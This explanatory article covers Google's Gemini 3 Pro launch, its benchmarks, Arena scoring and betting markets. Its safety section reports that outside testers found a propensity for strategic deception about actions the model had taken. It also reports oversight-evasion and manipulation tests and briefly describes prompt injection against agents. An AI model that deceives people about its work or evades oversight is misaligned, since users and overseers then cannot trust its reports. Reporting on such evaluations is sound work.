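# Gemini 3 Pro: Google's November 2025 release, its leaderboard lead and what followed

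## What Google released on 18 November 2025

Gemini 3 Pro is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and other data to reply to prompts. Google released it as a preview on 18 November 2025, together with Antigravity, a coding platform where the model works as an agent, carrying out a series of actions toward a goal instead of returning a single answer. Google also announced Deep Think, a slower mode that uses more computation on hard questions, but held it back for further safety testing. Gemini 3.1 Pro later replaced the model, and by late 2026 Google had moved on to Gemini 4.

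Google's previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had led LMArena for more than six months, chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote in the launch post, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. LMArena is the best-known public ranking, and its users vote blind between two models' answers. Gemini 3 Pro went straight to first place with a score of 1501. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released GPT-5.1 less than a week earlier, as Smith noted in *Gemini 3 and Antigravity, explained* (2025), and Elon Musk's company xAI had released Grok 4.1 the day before. Smith read Google's launch as an attempt to recover the standing it lost when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Developers had been waiting for the new model. After weeks of hints on social media, its technical summary leaked early on the morning of the launch, according to Goldman (2025), in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping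 rollout*.

### How Google built the model

That summary, the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is the main public source on how the model is built. It describes Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer. A transformer, the standard neural network behind language models, cuts text into tokens (short words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. In an ordinary transformer, every token uses all of the layers' parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

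A mixture-of-experts model has layers with many parallel sub-networks, called "experts". A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. Google gave no figures for Gemini 3 Pro, but as an invented example, suppose a layer has 64 experts and the router picks two. The model can then store what it learns in 64 experts' worth of parameters, while each token needs only about two experts' worth of computation. Adding more experts barely changes the computation per token, but it does require more memory, because the next token may need any of the experts and so all of them have to stay loaded.

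Google DeepMind did not publish a parameter count. Addy Osmani called the design "trillion-scale" in *What's New in Gemini 3.0* (2025). Osmani is a director at Google Cloud AI and worked on the release, but he was writing in a personal capacity, and the phrase is too vague to establish a parameter count. Google DeepMind attributes part of the improvement over earlier models to changes in the architecture but does not name them.

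Google trained Gemini 3 Pro from scratch on its own Tensor Processing Units, chips specialised for neural network arithmetic. The model accepts any mix of text, images, audio and video up to 1 million tokens at once, enough for an entire code repository, and can write up to 64,000 tokens of text. Its knowledge cutoff is January 2025, so it needs a search tool to answer questions about later events.

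Google says the training data includes public web pages, code, images, audio, video, licensed material, data from users of its products, and synthetic data from AI models, but it doesn't give proportions. The *Google Transparency Report*, a review of the company's disclosures by Stanford's research centre CRFM, gave Google a score of zero on whether it names the main sources of user data in its training.

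Gemini 3 Pro is also a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers commonly teach this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at each problem, such as an equation with a known solution, and writes out its working each time. A program then compares the final answers with the correct one, runs tests on code, or verifies each line of a formal proof. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the working in successful attempts becomes more likely and the working in failed attempts less likely. Over many problems, the model learns habits that tend to produce correct answers, such as trying a second method or rechecking a calculation, without anyone having to specify them. However, the program checks only the result, so an attempt that reaches the right answer by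 chance or exploits a gap in the tests earns the same reward as a sound solution.

Google DeepMind describes its reinforcement learning in one sentence of the model card, which states that the methods could draw on data from multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. The mention of theorem-proving suggests automatic checking, but Google has not disclosed how many problems it used, how it set the rewards or how much of the training went into this stage.

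Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the longer safety document, gives a few more details. Google fine-tuned the model on reasoning generated by other reasoning models. During reinforcement learning it penalised long reasoning to make the model more efficient, and "with some minor exceptions" it computed the other rewards without reference to the reasoning text. Leaving the text out of those rewards is a safety measure, because reading a model's written steps is one of the few ways to find out why it did something, and a developer who rewards steps for looking good may teach the model to conceal whatever doesn't. On Google's two measures, 99.98% of transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. These results are reassuring about readability, but they don't establish that the written steps produced the answer,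 as the AI commentator who blogs as thezvi pointed out in *Gemini 3*.

### Price and distribution

Developers paid $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, according to Google's *Start building with Gemini 3*. At those rates, a 100,000-token prompt, about the length of a novel, with a 5,000-token answer cost 26 cents. Google also let people use the model free, within limits, in AI Studio, its site for trying out models.

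Pichai wrote that Google had never before put a Gemini model into Search on the day of its release. Within Search, the model was available only in AI Mode, the conversational version, and only to subscribers to AI Pro or Ultra, which cost $20 and $250 a month, according to Smith. The launch list did not include AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, which reached 2 billion people a month. The model had a larger immediate audience in the Gemini app, where everyone got it and where Pichai counted more than 650 million monthly users. Businesses could use it through Google's cloud services, Vertex AI and Gemini Enterprise, and programmers through Google's developer tools or other companies' editors, such as Cursor and JetBrains.

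### Antigravity and Gemini Agent

In *Google Antigravity* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison called the new platform "a fair bit more interesting" than just another copy of Microsoft's popular code editor, VS Code, which he had first taken it for. One part is an ordinary editor, where a person types and the model makes suggestions. It also has a manager view, where a person starts several agents, gives each a task and watches their progress. The agents can use the editor, the terminal (the window for typed commands) and, through a Chrome extension, a web browser.

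Osmani describes a small job: adding a dark-mode switch to an app's settings, with a moon icon, a saved preference and tests. The agent breaks the request into subtasks, writes a plan and edits the project's files. It runs commands in the terminal, then opens the app in the browser to check whether the change looks right. If something is wrong, it goes back to the code, and it stops when it judges the job complete.

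As it works, the agent produces what Google calls Artifacts: task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings. Google's *Build with Google Antigravity* (2025) presented these as a way to trust an agent without reading a log of every command it ran. A developer who dislikes an icon can comment on the screenshot, as they would on a shared document, and the agent acts on the comment without stopping. This is convenient, but the developer then checks the work largely through material the agent prepared. Osmani, though enthusiastic, wrote that human review "remains essential".

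Google offered the Antigravity preview free to individuals and let them swap Gemini for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The first complaints were about capacity. On launch day, Willison asked Antigravity to help update a plugin. It worked at first, then stopped with an error message about an overloaded model provider. Users also hit usage limits that refreshed every five hours. Google responded that very few heavy users would ever reach them, Çelebi reported in *Google announces its agent-first coding tool Antigravity* (2025).

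A tool of this design is harder to secure, because an agent that both reads web pages and runs commands may follow text planted by an attacker as though it came from the user. This is called prompt injection. Google DeepMind listed several defences for Gemini 3 Pro, including classifiers that look for such text, the removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation. It published no figures on how often these defences work, and thezvi complained about the omission.

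Antigravity has outlasted Gemini 3 Pro, the model it launched with. Google released version 2.0 in May 2026, and in June the platform's command-line tool replaced Gemini CLI, Google's earlier terminal agent, for individual users, according to Real Python's *Google Antigravity*. The manager view became a separate desktop application, which Google describes as a command center for running several agents in parallel and scheduling tasks. Antigravity still offers competitors' models, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 became available to eligible cloud customers in October, according to GadgetBond's *Google Antigravity adds Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5* (2026). *Googleov Antigravity dosegnuo pet milijuna tjedno aktivnih korisnika*, from the Croatian technology site Bug.hr, reports five million weekly users and a rise of more than 60% in daily use since October. The workflow has changed less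 than the form of the product. In *The complete guide to Google Antigravity*, published in November, Copes (2026) still starts a first task with a plan and has an agent test the page in a browser. The guide now uses Gemini 4 and has sections on permissions and a sandbox, which limits what an agent can access. Varun Mohan, who leads Antigravity, was also discussing Gemini 4 by the end of that month in Schneider (2026), *How agents are reshaping software engineering*.

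For people who don't write code, Google launched Gemini Agent inside the Gemini app, at first only on the web and only for Ultra subscribers in the United States. Google's *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app* gives the example of a user who wants to rent a mid-size SUV for next week's trip for under $80 a day. The agent finds the flight details in the user's email, compares rentals within the budget and prepares the booking. It should then ask for confirmation before it pays. 9to5Google described another demonstration that began with the words "organize my inbox".

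Google's help page, *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, is more cautious than the demonstrations. It advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks and warns that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop a mistake. By mid-2026 Google was promoting this kind of work as "Tasks in Gemini", and users could start a task by forwarding an email.

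### The safety assessment

Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises the company had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card. It also published results under its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model has become dangerous enough to need extra protection. The framework centers on Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could pose a severe risk without added safeguards. Lower alert thresholds serve as early warnings.

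Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro reached no Critical Capability Level. It later used that conclusion to clear Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning in the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* that Flash was less capable and so was unlikely to reach any level either.

Gemini 3 Pro came closest in cybersecurity. Google had a set of 50 hacking exercises, 12 of them hard, each testing one step of an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which met the alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had already done. An exercise counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 75 attempts, so the score is a poor measure of reliability. The new model also had extra tools, including web search, and Google DeepMind warns against a strict comparison. It solved two of the 11 using a shortcut that the designers had not intended,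 but Google's experts counted them because they judged that it could probably have solved both the intended way.

Google then tested Gemini 3 Pro on a newer set of 13 exercises, each simulating a whole attack from reconnaissance to the final break-in. The model completed none of them, so Google placed it below the critical level. thezvi objected that the model had passed the old test, and that Google was dismissing that result using a new test outsiders could not inspect. The objection has some merit because, although a whole attack is a better measure of danger than a single step, Google called the results preliminary and gave no partial scores, so readers cannot tell how far the model got.

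The result on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons also depends on a change in method. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold in this area, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro stayed under the threshold, but by then Google had revised the framework to give more weight to expected real-world harm than to capability alone. There are decent grounds for the revision, since experts who tested the new model found that it mainly saved time in gathering public information and left out detail that a novice would need. But the lower result is not evidence that Gemini 3 Pro knows less than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

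Google tested how well its models could manipulate people, using 610 participants recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Some talked with a chatbot that had instructions to win them over to a position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while others read flashcards with ordinary arguments. Google measured their opinions before and after, and whether they would donate to a cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both influenced participants more than the flashcards did on most measures, with no significant difference between the two models. In separate tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Google didn't report how often.

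thezvi objected that Google published odds ratios, two of them 3.44 and 3.57, without the underlying rates. This is more than a quibble. With an odds ratio of 3.5, a technique that changes 1% of minds on flashcards would change a little over 3% through the chatbot, while one that changes 30% would change 60%. Those would be very different findings, and the published ratio fits both.

In AI research, the remaining domain with formal limits, Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled its predecessors' scores on two of five engineering tasks but stayed well below the alert threshold. Google treats misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as an exploratory domain. In Google's tests, the model solved 3 of 11 challenges on working out its own circumstances and 1 of 4 on evading oversight.

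Outside testers checked, among other things, whether the model would deceive a user or developer about actions it had taken, and found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this could happen, rarely, when agents do real work. They thought severe harm very unlikely, because the model is poor at stealth and at understanding its own situation. thezvi doubted that this was the right reason for calm, and argued that even clumsy deception does users considerable harm. The finding is directly relevant to Antigravity, where a developer relies on the agent's own account of what it did.

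Google's staff also found transcripts in which the model wrote that it was in an artificial environment. In one, from training, it wrote, "My trust in reality is fading". The staff looked for cases where it had deliberately underperformed on a test and found none.

Critics complained that Google's safety report identified the outside testers only as "third party evaluator(s)". Google named some of them in its launch post, where it said it had given early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and had obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode, among others. Isaac and Larter (2025) named the same three firms in December in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*. Google did not match testers to findings in any of these texts, so readers could not tell whom to ask about the result on deception.

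## The LMArena score, the benchmark results and Deep Think

The first result in Google's launch post was the LMArena score of 1501. Bettors also used the rankings from LMArena, later renamed Arena, to settle wagers on which company had the best model, so its scoring method matters.

### How votes become a score

Visitors to the site type their own prompts, and Arena fits a statistical model, called Bradley–Terry, to all their blind votes. This gives each AI model a single score, chosen so that the gaps between scores match as closely as possible how often the models beat each other. If two models have scores A and B, then

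P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a head-to-head vote, and a model with a 400-point lead has about a 91% chance. These predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 points to every model would not change them. Gemini 3 Pro was the first language model to pass 1500, according to VentureBeat (2025), but that threshold has no special meaning.

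Gemini 3 Pro's lead at launch was modest. Grok 4.1 Thinking, the stronger version of xAI's new model, scored 1484, 17 points behind. That gap implies that Gemini 3 Pro would win 1/(1 + 10^(−17/400)), or about 52%, of the votes between the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1451, and a 50-point lead over it implies about 57%. The improvement was much larger in web development, where users compare working pages and Gemini 3 Pro scored 280 points higher than its predecessor, which implies about 83% of the votes.

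Voters tend to favour long answers with headings, bold text and bullet points, even when the content is no better. Arena adjusts for this with style control, which adds each answer's length and formatting to the statistical model as variables. This lets Arena estimate how much a longer answer, for example, raises the chance of a win, and exclude that effect from a model's score. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes the same technique for two other biases that the site corrected in May 2026, including a tendency to vote for the answer on the left. The 1501 score was probably style-controlled, because the changelog treats the search ranking, which lacked the adjustment, as an exception. Style control covers only the features Arena measures, so it can't remove every superficial advantage. It may also discount some real quality when an answer is longer for good reason.

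The score was also preliminary, because it came from votes cast before the release, when Gemini 3 Pro was on the site anonymously. Since September 2025, Arena has marked such scores as preliminary until the public version collects enough fresh votes. By early 2026 the score had reportedly settled near 1489, but Arena's changelog doesn't list scores and so doesn't confirm the figure. A fall of 12 points would lower the model's expected share of votes by less than two percentage points. The score could fall without the model becoming worse, because users bring different prompts after a launch. In January 2026 Arena also began to apply its filters more consistently, including one that discards conversations where the user tries to find out which model is answering, though it reported minimal changes to the rankings.

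### The dispute over private testing

Seven months before the launch, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that the largest companies had unfair advantages on LMArena. They could test several variants of a model privately and publish only the best score. One provider tested 27, according to the paper. Picking the top scorer inflates its score even if the variants are all equally good. If 27 identical variants each get a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, which is more than Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Grok.

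The paper's other main complaint was about unequal access to data. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data from the site's battles, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit laboratories. To test how much this data could help, the researchers fine-tuned models on a fixed training budget and varied the proportion of training data that came from the Arena. A moderate amount produced a relative gain of 112% on ArenaHard, an automated test with Arena-style prompts, but did little for other tasks. This is good evidence that a company could train a model to do well on the Arena without making it much better in general, but not that any particular company did so.

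LMArena disputed several of the figures. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it put the share of open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%, because the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. It also rejected the claim that testing before release could add 100 points or more, saying the numbers behind that claim were unrelated to Chatbot Arena, the site's original name. The Decoder reported that LMArena tried to meet every provider's request for testing within its capacity and published a score only for the model that a company released.

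Willison was disappointed by that last answer, because a company could still submit dozens of variants and release whichever scored highest. His objection is fair, since the company can still choose its product by what Arena voters like, and smaller laboratories get fewer chances to do the same. New votes after a release should correct for luck in the winning score, which is marked preliminary until enough of them come in.

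The paper came out too early to cover Gemini 3 Pro. Google was one of the four companies with most of the data, and it tested the model on Arena before release, since the 1501 score came from votes cast before then. Neither Google's launch post nor Arena's changelog gives the number of variants it tried, so the launch score warrants caution, but there is no direct evidence that choosing the best variant inflated it.

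*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues more broadly that preference rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical queries, not how well a model performs in long, consequential tasks. Arena has since moved some way toward this view, adding a separate ranking for agents in June 2026 that uses signals such as retries and users' disapproval instead of relying on votes alone. Persuasiveness can't fully explain Gemini 3 Pro's high ranking, though, because the model also did well on tests with fixed answers.

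### Google's comparison table

Kellogg (2025), in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, transcribed Google's benchmark table from the leaked model card, and the official figures matched it. These are some of the rows:

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.5% | 21.6% | 26.5% | 13.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 4.9% | 17.6% | 13.6% |
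| MathArena Apex | 23.4% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 72.7% | 11.4% | 3.5% | 36.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.2% | 59.6% | 76.3% | 77.2% |

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, and the models answered without tools. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.1 by 11 points, but Kellogg noticed that the table left out GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's slower and more expensive model, which scored 30.7% in a separate Google chart. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over that model was about 7 points.

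ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles on small grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple invented example, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with colour. The designers make the rules unfamiliar so that a model can't rely on remembered answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as measuring generalisation from a few examples of a new task. For this reason, Gemini 3 Pro's result was the most striking in the table. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified it.

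MathArena Apex collects contest problems that earlier models almost never solved. Gemini 3 Pro solved about a quarter of them, while its rivals solved almost none. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can interpret what is on a computer screen, a skill an agent needs to operate software.

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software, Gemini 3 Pro finished just behind both rivals, though some coverage, including *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*, put it first. The order isn't very meaningful, because scores depend on the tools and instructions that surround the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 73% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 71% on its results page, *Gemini 3 Pro*. The models were close to tied on coding, while Gemini 3 Pro had large leads in mathematics and abstract puzzles.

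### What outside testers found

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, had access to Gemini 3 Pro before its release. Its Intelligence Index combines ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and tool use, which it runs itself under the same conditions for every model. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was the first Google model to lead the index. It came first in five of the ten tests and scored 73 overall, three points above GPT-5.1. Its 37% on Humanity's Last Exam confirmed Google's figure.

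Running the index on Gemini 3 Pro cost $1,201, more than on any other model at the time except Grok 4, which cost $1,888. Gemini 3 Pro used fewer tokens than Gemini 2.5 Pro but cost 12% more in total because its price per token was higher. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), published a week later, lists 92 million output tokens for Gemini 3 Pro, 81 million for GPT-5.1 and 48 million for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 still cost more in total than Gemini 3 Pro because of its higher prices.

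Gemini 3 Pro's least flattering result came from AA-Omniscience, the same company's test of factual knowledge. The test has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Models have no search tool and are told to answer only if they are confident, because a wrong answer is worse than none. The main index, which runs from −100 to 100, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 13, ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 10 and GPT-5.1 with 2.

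Its hallucination rate, however, was 88%. This does not mean that 88% of its answers were false. The measure takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and asks what share of them it got wrong, as opposed to declining or giving a partly correct answer:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It gave wrong answers to 88% of the rest, or about 41% of all questions, and declined or was partly correct on only about 6%.

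Anthropic's models were better at declining to answer when they didn't know. The hallucination rate was 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 48% for Sonnet 4.5 and 58% for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1's rankings in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) and the later Opus report suggest a rate between 48% and 58%. Secondary reports gave GPT-5.1 rates of 5%, which looks like a misprint, and 81%, which is the figure for the older GPT-5.

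Gemini 2.5 Pro had also scored 88%, so the new model answered many more questions correctly than its predecessor but was no more likely to decline when it lacked the answer. This weakens the launch post's claim of "a high degree of reliability", which followed a list of scores that included a factual quiz. Arena votes can also miss this problem, because a voter who doesn't know the answer may reward a confident guess. Google reduced the rate within three months. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it was 38 points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which puts it at about 50%.

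Artificial Analysis also inferred from Gemini 3 Pro's record accuracy on the test that it might be much larger than its competitors, because among models whose size is public, larger ones tend to recall more facts. This fits Osmani's "trillion-scale" remark, but training data also affects factual recall.

Epoch AI also ranked Gemini 3 Pro first at release, out of 147 models, on an index that combines many benchmarks. But it scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two tests closer to paid work. It scored 40% to Sonnet's 43% on GDPval, which has tasks from 44 occupations, and 1% to Sonnet's 2% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects.

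METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to show how its success rate changes with the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR stresses that the time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works, and that real jobs are usually messier than the tests.

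METR added Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026 and puts its 50% time horizon at 3 hours 44 minutes, compared with 39 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and just over 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models already had higher estimates by then. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, but the margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 4.5 is 2.7 to 10.4 hours, which includes Gemini 3 Pro's figure.

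### Deep Think

After the extra safety testing, Deep Think reached AI Ultra subscribers in the Gemini app on 4 December 2025. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (2025) attributes Deep Think's results to "advanced parallel reasoning", which explores several hypotheses at once. Versions built on Gemini 2.5 had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

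The standard model follows one line of reasoning, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Deep Think follows several, which gives it more chances to reach the right answer. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of eight would succeed about 94% of the time. In practice the benefit is smaller, because the attempts come from the same model and tend to make the same mistakes. The system also has to recognise which answer is right. Google hasn't said how many lines of reasoning Deep Think runs or how it chooses among them.

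On ARC-AGI-2, Deep Think scored 45.1% against the standard model's 31.1%. Parallel reasoning may not account for the whole gain, because Deep Think could also run code, and Google's chart marked its bar differently from the standard model's. On Humanity's Last Exam, where neither had tools, the gain was only 3.5 points, from 37.5% to 41.0%. Trying several ideas helps more when the model can check them, as in a puzzle where any proposed rule must fit the examples, than when it lacks a fact.

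Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.81 per ARC-AGI-2 task, while GPT-5.1 cost $1.17 and solved far fewer, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever*. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Deep Think raised the score on the older and easier ARC-AGI-1 from 75% to 87.5%, but the cost per task rose about 90-fold, from $0.49 to an estimated $44.26.

The *Addendum* concluded from the ARC-AGI-2 scores that Google had made a major training breakthrough that OpenAI and Anthropic had not. Later results make this less likely, or at least suggest that any such advantage was brief. ARC Prize (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.5 reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task within a week of the launch, and that a system that used Gemini 3 Pro to repeatedly propose and refine solutions reached 54% at about $30 per task. According to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, GPT-5.2 Thinking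 scored 52.9% in December at $1.90 per task, surpassing Deep Think at a much lower cost.

Google upgraded Deep Think in February 2026. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports that the new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. It also describes how the mathematician Lisa Carbone used the mode to find a logical flaw that peer reviewers had missed in a technical paper. The earlier ARC-AGI-2 score of 45.1% is not directly comparable because the upgraded mode, despite its name, ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, as thezvi pointed out in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. That model scored 77.1% without Deep Think, at $0.96 per task, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. Most of the improvement therefore came from the better underlying model, and the extra reasoning added about 7 points.

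### The same tests in late 2026

By November 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had dropped to 55th of the 240 models on Epoch AI's index. The best ARC-AGI-2 score on Epoch's page was 95%, so the test that had set Gemini 3 Pro apart no longer separated the leading models well. ARC Prize had moved on to ARC-AGI-3. The best results were 55% on Humanity's Last Exam and 83% on SWE-bench Verified, the latter only 10 points above Gemini 3 Pro's. The top score on the Remote Labor Index had risen from low single digits to 41%.

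METR's longest estimate on Epoch's page was 17 hours 25 minutes, but METR considers its tasks reliable only up to 16 hours. Google again led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking, this time with Gemini 4 Carbon, whose index of 54 was four times Gemini 3 Pro's winning score a year earlier.

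## Bets on the release date and on the best model

People bet on Gemini 3 well before Google released it. Some bet on the launch date, and others on which company would have the best model at the end of a given month or year. Most of the trading described here took place on Polymarket, an offshore exchange that uses cryptocurrency, and on Kalshi, which US regulators oversee.

Both sites sell event contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. On Kalshi, prices run from 1 to 99 cents, and holders can sell before the outcome is known, as PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025) explains. Polymarket works in much the same way but also allows prices in tenths of a cent. Shortly before Google's launch settled the question, a share in "Gemini 3.0 released on November 18" cost about 65 cents. A buyer stood to gain 35 cents if Google launched that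 day and to lose 65 cents if it didn't. If p is the probability of a launch, the average profit per share in dollars, before fees, is

p × 0.35 − (1 − p) × 0.65 = p − 0.65

The bet breaks even when p is 65%, so people read a price of 65 cents as a 65% chance. A trader who puts the chance at 80% expects to make 15 cents a share by buying, while one who puts it at 50% has a reason to bet against the outcome. Their trades move the price until it reflects their collective belief, weighted by how much money each is willing to risk.

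### The release date

Under the terms reproduced in Accrue's *Gemini 3.0 released by...?*, Polymarket counted the model as released once Google had publicly announced it and opened it to the general public. An open beta or a waiting list that anyone could join counted, but private testing did not. Google's launch therefore qualified even though the company called the model a preview. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, required only that some members of the public have access through Google's websites or API.

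Polymarket traders exchanged $16.4 million on whether Gemini 3.0 would be released by a given deadline, such as 30 November. They exchanged another $13.5 million on the exact release day, according to Accrue's *What day will Gemini 3.0 be released?*, including $9.3 million on the contract for 18 November. The next most traded contract, for 19 November, drew $475,000. These totals overstate the money at risk, because a share that changes hands five times is counted five times.

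Many early bets were on dates that passed without a launch. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, counts 1,740 traders and $879,000 in volume on a release by 15 October. A rumour then put the release in the last ten days of October. Liam (2025), in *Gemini 3.0 released by...?*, a post for an AI forecasting product, dismissed the rumour but gave December a 40% chance, the highest of any month. Google released the model in November.

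By early November, Manifold's traders had become cautious about any single release day. No day up to 10 November was priced above 4%, and the prices for 3 to 10 November added up to only about 12%. The market's creator, who trades as Bayesian, planned to buy whichever Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday was cheapest between then and mid-December, paying no more than about 6 cents, and Google did launch on a Tuesday. In *On what DAY will Gemini 3 be released?*, Bayesian (2025) advised traders to assume that others knew something they didn't if a day rose above 20 cents.

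Polymarket's market on a release by 15 November drew 3,810 traders and $5 million, by Struct's count. Google released the model three days after that deadline. On 17 November, Malik (2025) reported in *Google Gemini 3 Dropping This Month?* that users said they had seen Gemini 3 in some Google products. Malik also reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had replied with two "thinking" emojis to a Polymarket post that gave a 69% chance for 22 November, presumably meaning a launch by that date. Pichai's reply is awkward evidence because he was reacting to the odds and may then have moved them.

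The clearest clue to the release date came on the day itself, when Google DeepMind's model card appeared on Google's public storage site and then disappeared. The file's title included that day's date. A note on a saved copy gives the time as 13:16 in central Europe, or 7:16 a.m. in New York. Goldman's report of the launch is timed at 11 a.m. in New York, so anyone who saw the card had up to about four hours to trade on it.

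The record is too sparse to match each clue to a jump in the odds. The last price changes that Accrue lists imply about 65 cents for 18 November, 16 cents for the 19th and 8 cents for the 20th, so traders were already fairly sure of a launch that week. Those figures don't show whether the price reached 65 cents before or after the card appeared. The card would have been a good reason to buy, and the staff hints and early sightings probably explain some of the earlier optimism, but neither effect is documented. Some traders may have just noticed that few possible dates were left.

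### What "best model" meant

In Polymarket's monthly market on which company has the best AI model, "best" had a narrow meaning. The November 2025 contract paid out on the company whose model had the top Arena score at noon New York time on 30 November. According to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?*, Polymarket used the scores with style control off, meaning without the adjustment for length and formatting. It broke ties by alphabetical order of company name, so Google would have won a tie with OpenAI or xAI but lost one with Anthropic.

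A smaller Polymarket contract for October, listed by Struct, had the same noon check and alphabetical rule but used the scores with style control on. A company whose model wrote long, heavily formatted answers could in principle come first under one kind of contract but not the other. The 1501 in Google's launch post was probably a style-controlled score, and so not the one used to settle the main November market.

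A correct bet on the Arena ranking is weak evidence of which model is most capable. The contracts pay the same for a one-point lead as for a fifty-point lead, and they don't count a model that takes first place after the 12:00 deadline. They also use only the text ranking, and VentureBeat cautioned at the launch that first place there did not make Gemini 3 Pro the best at every kind of task.

Polymarket offered one bet with a broader test. It required Google to lead the Arena on 31 January 2026 and Gemini 3 to score at least 40% on both Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The bet attracted $177,000 in trades, according to Struct, compared with $29 million for the ordinary January market on the Arena ranking.

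Kalshi's monthly contracts name a particular model instead of a company, so the same leaderboard can produce opposite results on Kalshi and Polymarket. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Google won on Polymarket, but every model that Kalshi had listed lost. Under the rules for December 2026, Kalshi also checks the ranking at 10 a.m., two hours before Polymarket, and breaks ties differently.

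### The odds before and after the launch

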